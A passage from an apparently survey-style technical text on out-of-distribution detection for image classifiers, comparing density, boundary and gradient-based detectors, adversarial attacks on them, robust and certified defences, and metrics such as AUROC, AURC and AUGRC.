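|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 10 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The point 0 is unusual by both measures. They give the same result whenever unfamiliar features fall into a nearly empty region between the classes, which is where missing features or a drift towards a tie would put them. The point 10 is unusual only by density. fDBD doesn't distinguish it from 5, because the training mean is 0 and the score is 1 at both points.

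If the classes overlap, as in the earlier example with centres at −2 and 2, the agreement also fails at the boundary, where only a boundary detector would flag a new class.

A density also adds information when features shift in directions that don't affect the logits. This may happen with textures, the only one of the four ImageNet tests where nearest neighbours beat fDBD. Textures were also where the distance from the mean improved most on the plain boundary distance. ViM combines the energy with the size of the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training data. It scored 96.8% on textures but only 78.4% on photographs of places, where boundary distance alone scored 83.1%.

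## Adversarial images and detectors built on distance from the data

A density fitted to features helps detect unfamiliar inputs when their features fall where training data are rare. An adversarial image is an ordinary image with slight changes, so it stays close to the original in pixel space, and its features can fall in the middle of the wrong class's training features instead.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found a small change that caused a misclassification for every image they tried, in every network they studied. For handwritten digits, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Accuracy was still 51% under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

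### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the large effect of small pixel changes to the number of pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, the weights have average size m, and each value changes by ε. If every change pushes the score the same way, the score changes by ε × m × n, which grows with n even if ε stays fixed.

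Suppose a two-class classifier takes images with 3,072 values, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and computes the right class's lead as a weighted sum of those values, where the weights have an average absolute value of m = 0.2. Changing every value by 0.01 can then lower the lead by 0.01 × 0.2 × 3,072, or about 6.1. A lead of 3, which means 95% confidence in the right class, becomes a lead of 3.1 for the wrong class, with 96% confidence. Randomly raising or lowering each value by 0.01 would typically move the lead by only about 0.1.

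The Euclidean distance between the altered image and the original is 0.55. Two random CIFAR-10 photographs are typically about 19 apart, based on the pixel variances that Nalisnick and colleagues measured. The alteration changes the image's distance to any training image by at most 0.55, so it would barely change the score from a detector based on pixel distance.

Real networks make equally confident mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 network misclassify 87% of test images by changing the pixels by about a fifth of their standard deviation. The network gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

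### Low-probability pockets and their doubters

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested instead that adversarial examples form low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds. They compared these examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point even though a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting one.

Tanay and Griffin object in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) that the analogy with the rational numbers lacks a mechanism. One can define a classifier that errs on exactly the rational numbers, but it is unclear why training would produce such a strange classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that adversarial examples do not lie in fine pockets.

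Their own explanation, which assumes that the network is linear around an image, also has problems. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adversarial directions cross significantly more of a ReLU network's linear pieces than random directions do, which contradicts this assumption. However, neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, so small effects could still add up across them. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists other explanations, including that networks rely on patterns that predict the label well but are fragile under small changes.

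A set can have low probability without having low density, so density detectors could fail even if the pockets account is correct. Under a normal distribution, for example, the rational numbers have probability zero, but the density at each of them is nearly the same as at the points around it, so a density threshold could not pick them out. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), Gilmer and colleagues rejected the assumption that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than legitimate data. If they are right, even an exact p(x) would not reveal adversarial examples.

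### Close to the wrong class

The same problem arises in feature space. In the earlier example with two classes centred at −5 and 5, suppose an alteration moves an image of the left class from −5 to 5. The image is now 5 units from the boundary and at a point where the density is 0.20, like a typical member of the right class, so a boundary detector and a density detector would both accept it.

Many adversarial alterations are detectable. Suppose a second feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, and the alteration also moves it from 0 to 4. The squared distance to the nearest class is then 16, well above the threshold of 5.99 that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. But changing the label does not require moving the second feature, so the detector relies on a side effect of the alteration.

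Experiments suggest that which measure is useful for detecting adversarial images depends on the classifier's confidence. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that predictive uncertainty tracked the strength of an attack only where the classifier had low confidence and its prediction was starting to change. Where confidence was high, the closeness of an image's features to its predicted class was more useful. They concluded that no single measure works in every condition.

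### One feature density for two tasks

Lee and colleagues used their Mahalanobis detector for both OOD and adversarial images. In both cases, they computed the class means and covariances from ordinary training images, but not the weights that combine the layers. For the adversarial tests, they fitted those weights with a logistic regression trained on 10% of the test images, together with altered images, to tell the two apart. They evaluated the detector on the rest.

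Calling this method a single detector for two tasks is therefore a slight overstatement. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on both problems, describes it as the same method with different parameters for each.

The table gives the AUROC for residual networks under four standard attacks. The first number in each pair is for a detector fitted on the attack used in the test, and the second is for one fitted only on FGSM, the simplest of the four.

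| Training data | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 99.6% / 98.9% | 91.6% / 78.1% | 95.8% / 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8% | 96.9% / 96.4% | 85.3% / 82.0% | 91.8% / 91.0% |
| House numbers | 99.6% | 97.2% / 95.4% | 95.7% / 72.2% | 92.2% / 86.7% |

These results are strong and mostly carry over from one attack to another. The main exception is DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, so its images may be harder to detect.

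An older detector in the same comparison, which combined a kernel density estimate of the features with the maximum softmax probability, failed when tested on an attack it wasn't fitted on. On a CIFAR-10 network of another design, DenseNet, its AUROC against BIM was 96.8% when fitted on BIM images but only 3.1% when fitted on FGSM images. In the second case, it ranked nearly all of the altered images as more ordinary than the real ones. BIM can push an image well past the decision boundary, which makes the classifier more confident, so a detector that had learned to expect low confidence on altered images would rank them in the wrong order.

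All four attacks were designed to fool the classifier, and none of them took the detector into account.

### Attacks on the detector itself

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, altered images to change whether a detector classed them as out-of-distribution. The detector, a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, had been among the best at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

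The alterations could raise or lower an image's score. A photograph of a crab from CIFAR-100 had a Mahalanobis score of about 1,000, typical of ID images, and a barely visible change raised it to about 2,800, typical of OOD images. For an aeroplane from CIFAR-10, a similar change lowered the score from about 2,800 to 600. These are single examples, so to measure the effect on AUROC, Fort altered 128 OOD images to score like ID images and left the ID images unchanged.

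The table shows the results when no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The detector based on CLIP, a model trained on images and text, compares an image with the names of the ID and OOD classes, so it needs the names of the expected OOD classes in advance.

| Detector | OOD images | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
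| Maximum softmax probability | CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP with class names | CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | below 10% |
| Mahalanobis | House numbers | 99.4% | 34.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | House numbers | 97.2% | 43.2% |

Unaltered house numbers are much easier to detect than unaltered CIFAR-10 images, yet both distances did worse on altered house numbers than on altered CIFAR-10 images. Good performance on far OOD inputs therefore does not indicate resistance to attack. On CIFAR-10, performance fell much less with the relative distance than with the plain one, but this advantage mostly disappeared on house numbers.

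Averaging the scores of two models recovered part of the loss. Fort tested this on smaller input images, where the attack reduced single models to about 55% with the plain distance and 69% with the relative distance. The ensembles reached 68.7% and 78.6%, even though the attack targeted the averaged score. The better ensemble still fell 19 points from its original 97.7%.

The attack was much less effective on smaller images. CIFAR images have 32 × 32 pixels, but Fort had enlarged them to 384 × 384 before altering them, which gave the attack 144 times as many values to change. When he altered the small originals instead, the AUROC of the plain distance fell only from 98.0% to 93.1%. This fits the explanation that many small effects add up. Ordinary photographs have far more pixels than CIFAR images, so this result gives little reason to expect the detector to resist attacks on them.

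### Two assumptions about the opponent

OOD detection normally assumes that inputs come from an unknown source that doesn't depend on the detector. A selfie uploaded to a food classifier is out of distribution, but nobody chose its pixels to get past the detector's threshold. A detector for adversarial images has to be designed for an opponent who may know how it works.

The two assumptions call for different measures. Let h be the classifier's confidence, x a random ID image and z a random OOD image. The ordinary AUROC is the probability that h(x) > h(z). *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) also defines a worst-case version:

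worst-case AUROC = P( h(x) > max h(z′) )

where the maximum is over all images z′ within a distance ε of z. A weak spot that ordinary inputs almost never hit has little effect on the first measure. If there is one close to every OOD image, it can bring the second to zero.

An attack cannot try every z′, so it gives only an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC, since a better attack might find a higher h(z′). A certificate gives a lower bound. Suppose the classifier has a confidence of 0.9 on an ID photograph and 0.3 on an OOD image. An attack raises the OOD confidence to 0.6, and a certificate proves that no allowed change can raise it above 0.95. The ID photograph still has the higher confidence after the attack, but the certificate does not rule out a change that would reverse the order.

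This is why a detector that catches a fixed list of attacks may still fail against an opponent who adapts to it. In the two-feature example, the opponent could look for a change that moves only the first feature. Tuna and colleagues mention a defence with a separate detector that looked effective when Meng and colleagues proposed it but later failed against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Tests on fixed attacks are still common. *TriScore* (2026) evaluates its detector on ten attacks, but generates the images against the classifier alone. Its results apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the detector or doesn't try to evade it. That may be realistic in some settings, but the results don't show that the detector is robust to attacks designed to evade it.

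The two tasks can require opposite answers. Lee and colleagues want to flag a slightly altered photograph of a cat. Karunanayake and colleagues define a robust OOD detector as one that stays correct under any small change to the input, so it should accept the altered photograph because it still shows a cat. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes this second view and criticises earlier work for unnecessarily treating such images as OOD.

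### Training for robust detection

The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images as well as ordinary ones. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) measured how this affects the Mahalanobis detector and compared the result with the paper's own method, AROS.

AROS starts from an adversarially trained classifier and fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. It samples points where these Gaussians have low density and uses them as artificial OOD examples. Another layer moves each feature vector continuously towards a resting point, and training encourages ID and OOD features to settle at different resting points. If an attack displaces a feature vector slightly, the layer should move it back. The supporting theorem covers small displacements near a resting point, so it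 does not guarantee resistance to every small change in the pixels.

The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10 before and after an attack on the detector. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, in both ID and OOD images.

| Detector | OOD: CIFAR-100 | OOD: house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, ordinary training | 88.5% → 4.3% | 99.1% → 0.6% |
| Mahalanobis, adversarial training | 81.4% → 25.6% | 88.2% → 27.5% |
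| AROS | 88.2% → 80.1% | 93.0% → 86.4% |

Adversarial training alone lowered the Mahalanobis detector's score on unaltered images by 7 to 11 points and still left it far below chance under attack. AROS lost less, averaging 82.0% without an attack and 74.0% with one across 15 pairs of datasets. Over the same pairs, four detectors not designed for robustness averaged 83% to 93% without an attack and fell below 3% with one.

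The upper end of that range may overstate how much detection performance is lost in exchange for robustness. It comes from a detector with a reported AUROC of 100% on CIFAR-100, where no other method in the comparison exceeded 94.2%. The results for AROS are also self-reported, and an attack can fail because a defence makes adversarial images harder to find, even though they still exist. Mirzaei and Mathis did try an attack designed to adapt to defences, which lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 76.4%.

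### Smoothing without retraining

More recent methods are designed to avoid retraining. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes PRO, based on the observation that small changes lower the scores of OOD images more than those of ID images. PRO searches for small changes that lower an image's score, then scores the changed image.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, use random noise instead. Their method, ROSS, adds noise to an image 25 times and applies an existing detector to each copy. It takes the median of the scores, M, and their median absolute deviation from it, σ. High scores indicate ID images. If M is below a threshold t, which 95% of ID images exceed, the final score is simply M. Otherwise it is

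t + (M − t)(1 + λ/σ)

so a stable score earns a bonus. With t = 0.6, M = 0.8 and λ = 0.05, the result is 1.3 if σ = 0.02 but only 0.9 if σ = 0.1.

The next table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10. The first number in each pair is for attacks that make ID images look unfamiliar, and the second is for attacks that make OOD images look familiar. PRO and ROSS both use fDBD, Liu and Qin's boundary detector, as the underlying score.

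| Detector | Changes up to 2/255 | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 68.4% / 57.8% | 48.7% / 25.1% | 27.9% / 3.8% |
| fDBD | 76.2% / 69.5% | 58.9% / 43.5% | 35.5% / 17.9% |
| PRO | 82.7% / 74.9% | 72.4% / 47.6% | 54.1% / 19.6% |
| ROSS | 81.0% / 81.0% | 74.3% / 74.6% | 59.1% / 58.8% |

PRO helps mainly against the first kind of attack, while ROSS works about equally well against both. At 8/255, however, ROSS is not far above chance, and it falls to 42.6% and 44.7% when the training data is CIFAR-100.

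Even these figures may be too favourable. Stoica and colleagues computed their attacks from the underlying score, so it is unclear how ROSS would do against an opponent who accounts for the noise and the stability bonus.

ROSS does not change the classifier, so classification accuracy stays the same, but it is worse at detecting unaltered OOD images. One version averaged an AUROC of 84.7% on unaltered images from the six CIFAR-10 tests in OpenOOD, where Pasarkar and Dieng measured 89.8% for the plain softmax baseline. More noise makes ROSS more resistant to attack but worsens its detection of unaltered images further.

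### Certified bounds

A certificate bounds the effect of every allowed perturbation, including those from attacks not yet found. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) describes GOOD, a method that computes a lower and an upper bound on the output of every unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − b and both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, its output lies between 0.2 and 0.8. At the last layer, the bounds limit how far any class's score can exceed the others, which limits the confidence. With ten classes, for example, if no score can exceed another by more than 0.5, confidence cannot exceed 15.5%. Training lowers this confidence limit for a collection of OOD images.

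The bounds always hold, but they can be wider than necessary. If a and b were always equal, the output in the example would stay between 0.4 and 0.6. The extra width accumulates from layer to layer, which makes GOOD hard to train on photographs. Meinke and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by certifying only their small network that separates ID images from others, but they tested its guarantee only for changes of up to 0.01.

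Researchers usually test attacks at 8/255, about three times that size. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concludes that at 8/255, certified defences cannot compete with adversarially trained ones, whose robustness nobody has proved.

The 2023 smoothing method can certify any classifier without special training, but its certificates limit the Euclidean length of the whole change rather than the change to each pixel. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, so a certificate for a smaller length would not cover that change.

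*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) bases its test on the distance between an input's features and those of the nearest training example. It proves that the test detects adversarial examples if the alteration exceeds a minimum size. The proof does not cover smaller alterations that still fool the classifier.

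## One test for ordinary errors, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial images

Someone deciding whether to trust a classifier's answer usually doesn't care why it might be wrong. In *GIT*, Lust and Condurache (2023) therefore looked for a single detector that catches ordinary mistakes, OOD inputs and adversarial images. They compared it with three other detectors on all of these, which few studies had done.

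### Gradients and invariance transformations

GIT starts by altering the image in ways that shouldn't change its class. Three filters (Gaussian, median and Wiener) remove noise or blur. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, produces a fourth version. If noise caused the classifier's mistake, removing it may change the answer, whereas a correct answer should stay the same.

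GIT then measures how strongly each altered version conflicts with the original answer. Let y be the class predicted for the original image and p_y its probability for the altered one. GIT computes the loss −log p_y and its gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each weight in the network. It adds up the absolute values of the gradient in each layer. For the weights of the last layer, the sum is

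2(1 − p_y) × Σ_i |h_i|

where the h_i are the features of the altered image. If p_y is 0.99, the first factor is 0.02, and if p_y falls to 0.3, it is 1.4. GIT also computes these sums for the unaltered image, where p_y is simply the maximum softmax probability. A logistic regression turns the sums for each version into a score, and another combines the scores. GIT never estimates the input density.

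### Eleven kinds of test for four detectors

Lust and Condurache used two architectures, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, images of house numbers and ImageNet. One test used the network's mistakes on clean images and an equal number of correct answers. Three tests added different kinds of camera noise, and four used adversarial attacks, at a strength that made the network misclassify half the images. The last three tests paired OOD images with ID images that the network classified correctly.

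The test counted a noisy or attacked image as correct if the network still classified it correctly. Unlike in Lee and colleagues' test, a detector therefore gained nothing by merely detecting the alteration.

For each test, Lust and Condurache used 80% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. But in the main comparison, they fitted the detectors only on images altered by the FGSM attack, so the other tests show how well each detector works on kinds of failure it wasn't fitted on.

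The experiments compared GIT with the Mahalanobis detector, GraN and GradNorm. GraN, an earlier method by Lust and Condurache, uses gradients after Gaussian smoothing. GradNorm uses the last layer's gradient for a loss that compares the output with equal probabilities for all classes. The table gives some of the AUROCs for the residual networks.

| Training data | Failure to detect | Mahalanobis | GraN | GradNorm | GIT |
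|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary errors | 77.2% | 80.3% | 70.1% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Errors under Gaussian noise | 71.9% | 72.8% | 63.5% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM attack | 77.5% | 84.1% | 56.9% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool attack | 45.1% | 81.6% | 62.3% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | OOD: house numbers | 96.8% | 65.2% | 57.3% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | OOD: Tiny ImageNet | 74.0% | 78.9% | 71.6% | 88.0% |
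| CIFAR-10 | OOD: scenes (LSUN) | 80.2% | 83.5% | 72.0% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary errors | 48.8% | 81.1% | 64.7% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet | Errors under Gaussian noise | 60.8% | 84.4% | 73.2% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet | OOD: plants and animals | 42.2% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet | OOD: places | 47.3% | 89.6% | 85.6% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet | OOD: scenes (SUN) | 41.2% | 88.8% | 94.2% | 89.9% |

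GIT did best on every error and attack in the table but fell far behind the Mahalanobis detector on house numbers. The gap looks larger at a fixed threshold. At a true positive rate of 95%, the true negative rate was 88.6% for Mahalanobis and 8.3% for GIT. Lust and Condurache explain that the transformations can't move an OOD image back to a region where the network classifies correctly, because no filter can turn a house number into an animal. Fitting GIT on all eleven kinds of failure raised its AUROC on house numbers from 73.9% to 81.3% with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

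The detector was below chance on all three ImageNet OOD tests as well as on ordinary ImageNet errors (48.8%), so it failed on this network generally, and the 48.8% doesn't prove that a density score can't find mistakes. Fitting on a single attack may also have hurt it. With the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 10.7%, so reversing the ranking would have given 89.3%. The distances contained the information needed to separate the two datasets, but the fitted combination of layers ranked the inputs in the wrong direction.

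Lust and Condurache tested their own method, and they also developed GraN. They left out the maximum softmax probability, although Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that it detects ordinary errors well.

### What a density reveals about mistakes

Lust and Condurache say the Mahalanobis results are weak because correctly and incorrectly classified inputs near the boundary lie about equally far from the training data. Distance from the data doesn't show whether an input is on the right side of the boundary, but density can still help find mistakes if the boundary runs through a region where data are rare.

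The one-dimensional example shows both possibilities. Both classes have a standard deviation of 1, and every input is in-distribution. The table gives the AUROC for separating the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers.

| Class centres | Low density as the score | Low class probability as the score |
|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 88% | 96% |
| −1 and 1 | 20% | 80% |

With centres at −2 and 2, the density dips at the boundary, where the classifier makes its mistakes. The density detector does worse mainly because it also flags inputs at the outer edges, which the classifier nearly always gets right. With centres at −1 and 1, the classes overlap so much that the density is highest at the boundary, and the detector ranks the mistakes as the most ordinary inputs. The density is exact in both cases, so better estimation wouldn't help.

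This may be why the results vary so much between datasets. On ordinary CIFAR-100 errors with a residual network, the Mahalanobis detector scored 84.2% and GIT scored 81.3%.

Finding errors doesn't require any information about p(x). *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) uses only the class probabilities, but learns which combinations of classes tend to accompany mistakes. Its score is Σ d_ij p_i p_j, where the weight d_ij for each pair of classes is learned from examples of right and wrong answers. Suppose one image gets 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", and another gets 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "truck". Both have the same entropy, but if the weight is 1 for cats and dogs and 0.1 for cats and trucks, their scores are 0.42 and 0.042.

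In the paper's own tests, the method missed the fewest mistakes in 11 of 20 experiments when it accepted 95% of correct answers. Its AUROC was similar to that of the other methods.

### Out of distribution and out of scope

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor should find the classifier's errors, and that detecting OOD inputs is only a stand-in for this. It calls an input out of model scope if the classifier gets it wrong. Replacing the classifier with a better one can therefore change which inputs are out of scope, but not which are labeled OOD.

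Suppose a monitored classifier receives 100 inputs:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| OOD | 8 | 12 | 20 |

A perfect OOD detector flags all 20 OOD inputs, including the 8 that the model answers correctly, and misses the 8 ID inputs that the model gets wrong. As an error detector, it has only 60% precision and 60% recall. A perfect error detector would also flag 20 inputs, but 8 of them would be ID inputs. The model can answer OOD inputs correctly only under covariate shift.

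Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector in 54 scenarios, using two networks and 27 OOD datasets that covered new classes, covariate shifts and attacks. Even with new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger share under covariate shift and attack, and it also rejected many correct answers.

The share of errors that an OOD detector misses depends heavily on how many OOD inputs the test contains. If a classifier gets 6% of 10,000 ID images wrong and the test adds 10,000 images of new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. With only 100 images of new classes, it catches 14%. Benchmarks with equal numbers of ID and OOD images therefore make OOD detection look more useful for catching errors than it would be where unfamiliar inputs are rare.

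It is also unclear where OOD begins under covariate shift. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. These accuracies don't determine at which step an image stops being in-distribution.

They also compared six real detectors and found that the ranking changed with the goal. A detector called Outside-the-Box, which flags features outside the range seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching OOD inputs. Its recall for errors rose from 75% to 77% when they fitted it without the training images that the network misclassified.

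### Correct answers that may be luck

One reply is that a correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck and still deserve a flag, because a monitor has to act before anyone knows whether the answer is right. Suppose again that a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and a flag scores 0. The classifier in the table is right on 40% of OOD inputs, so accepting its answer on one scores 0.4 − 0.6 × 4 = −2 on average. Unless some other signal picks out the 8 correct answers, the best policy is to flag all 20 inputs, even though 8 of the flags will be false alarms.

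Accepting all 100 answers in the table would score 0 points, and a perfect OOD detector would raise this to 40. A perfect error detector would score 80, but it would have to identify which of the classifier's guesses happened to be right.

The reply is weaker when the classifier stays accurate despite the shift. At the first step of brightening, where the classifier is 80.4% accurate, accepting an image earns 0.02 points on average, so flagging it gains nothing. At the next step, accepting an image loses 1.24 points on average.

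These calculations need a measured accuracy, which is seldom available for inputs from an unknown source. Hodge and colleagues also point out that a system loses its safety guarantee outside the conditions its engineers designed it for. A correct answer doesn't restore that guarantee, which is a good reason to flag unfamiliar inputs even if the classifier often gets them right. But flagging unfamiliar inputs doesn't catch the 8 errors on familiar ones, so Guérin and colleagues' criticism still applies to those errors.

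### A comparison across four research fields

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make a similar criticism and support it with a much larger comparison. On six image datasets, they tested scores from OOD detection, misclassification detection, selective classification (where a model may decline to answer) and predictive uncertainty. The tests covered ordinary images, 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes, some close to the training classes and some far from them.

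Their measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the average of the error rates when one accepts only the most confident answer, then the two most confident, and so on until all are accepted. If only the third most confident of four answers is wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is about 0.15. Lower is better. A more accurate classifier gets a lower AURC even if it ranks its answers no better, which suits the goal of avoiding undetected errors.

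The table gives AURCs, multiplied by 1,000, for a vision transformer.

| Test | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary images | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |
| Wildlife cameras, ordinary images | 86.1 | 111 | 188 |
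| Wildlife cameras, new classes | 267 | 271 | 360 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. OOD methods did best on new classes far from the training classes, and they report that this advantage mostly disappears on closer ones. Mahalanobis doesn't fit this pattern neatly. It beat the baseline on CIFAR-10's classes, which count as close, but was much worse on new classes in the wildlife pictures. On ordinary and corrupted images, where the correct label is always one of the training classes, the baseline was clearly better.

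They also found a numerical fault that may have made the baseline look worse in other papers. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds very high ones to exactly 1 and creates ties. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for finding errors from 85.9% to 94.9% without changing the network or the method.

AURC has a weakness of its own. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, point out that it gives too much weight to errors with high confidence. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the number accepted. With one wrong answer among four:

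| Position of the wrong answer | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Third most confident | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Least confident | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Switching to AUGRC, a metric Jaeger helped propose, substantially changed the ranking of 13 scores on five of six datasets. The exact order in the earlier comparison is therefore less reliable than its general pattern.

### Newer detectors and double thresholds

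Many detectors have appeared since that comparison. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) evaluated 22 scores using both AURC and AUGRC. They grouped OOD datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space.

Scores based on class probabilities were best at finding ordinary errors in both a convolutional network and a transformer. The best scores for OOD inputs depended on the network. With the convolutional network, energy and the maximum logit did well on near OOD inputs, and Liu and Qin's fDBD was among the best on middle and far ones. With the transformer, scores that measure the error in reconstructing the features from a few main directions did better.

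Müller and Hein's normalised Mahalanobis distance beat the plain version in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional network, but was rarely among the best detectors there. On ImageNet, it was the best detector in 34% of cases, more than any other method. So although Mahalanobis distance did poorly in older comparisons, fitting the Gaussian to normalised features may give better results.

If one score is best at detecting OOD inputs and another at detecting misclassifications, a monitor can use both. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a classifier's answer only if an OOD score and a separate confidence score both pass their thresholds. They define precision as the share of accepted answers that are correct and given on ID inputs, and recall as the share of all ID inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. Their measure is the highest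 F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) that any pair of thresholds achieves.

In the example with 100 inputs, a perfect OOD detector alone accepts 80 answers, of which 72 are correct, so precision, recall and F1 are all 90%. If a confidence threshold then removes 4 of the 8 remaining errors and 2 correct answers, precision rises to 94.6%, recall falls to 87.5% and F1 rises to 90.9%.

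Li and colleagues report that adding an OOD score to the softmax confidence helps clearly with far OOD inputs but only marginally with near ones. Part of any gain comes from the measure, because a system with two thresholds can always ignore one of them, so its best F1 can't be lower than with a single score. Finding the best pair of thresholds also requires labelled OOD inputs. Li and colleagues count every accepted OOD input as a failure, even if its label is correct, so their measure assumes that correct labels on OOD inputs are luck.

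A flag from the OOD score doesn't show what is wrong with the input. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that several detectors for CIFAR-10, including Mahalanobis and energy, separated each kind of OOD input from ID images well. But their scores overlapped heavily between kinds, so they were much less useful for identifying which kind an image belonged to. An operator would need more information than the score to decide, for example, whether to clean the lens or call an expert.

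### Evidence from medicine and vehicles

Jaeger and colleagues included microscope images of tissue in their comparison. On ordinary tissue images, the transformer's AURC, multiplied by 1,000, was 0.09 with the softmax baseline and 1.23 with Mahalanobis. Under a shift that kept the same classes, the figures were 62.5 and 95.1, so the shift worsened AURC far more than the choice of score did.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite two other medical benchmarks whose results differ. In one, no score beat the softmax baseline across all sources of failure, while in the other, OpenMIBOOD, scores based on features did best. OpenMIBOOD tests OOD detection, so the benchmarks' different goals may explain much of the disagreement.

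Lust and Condurache adapted GIT to a network that locates objects in driving photographs, and used GIT's output as the confidence in each detected object. They measured mean average precision, which rises when real objects get higher confidence than false detections. On clean images, GIT raised the score from 0.43 to 0.50, while an ensemble scored 0.49. On images with Gaussian noise, the unmodified network scored 0.12, the ensemble 0.17 and GIT 0.28, although they had fitted GIT only on clean images. A detector that scores 0.28 would still be a poor basis for driving.

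Hodge and colleagues' traffic-sign example shows why a car would need more than one kind of monitor. Besides the Chinese sign that the engineers never planned for, they describe a rare European sign with few training images and a sign that the network failed to learn because of how the engineers trained it. A density score could flag the rare sign. If the training data contained many examples of the badly learned sign, the score would probably accept it, and only an error detector might catch it.

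These medical and driving results come from collected images, not from monitors running in a hospital or on the road. Smyth's antenna test was closer to real use because it detected an unexplained disturbance in working equipment. A similar trial with a modern network would also have to record how often the flags led someone to correct a mistake, which AUROC and AURC don't measure.

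## What detectors built on classifiers can recognise as new

Guérin and colleagues argued that detecting OOD inputs is a poor substitute for detecting errors. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detectors aren't even designed to detect OOD inputs. They mainly criticise detectors that reuse a classifier trained only on ID data, such as the softmax baseline, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance.

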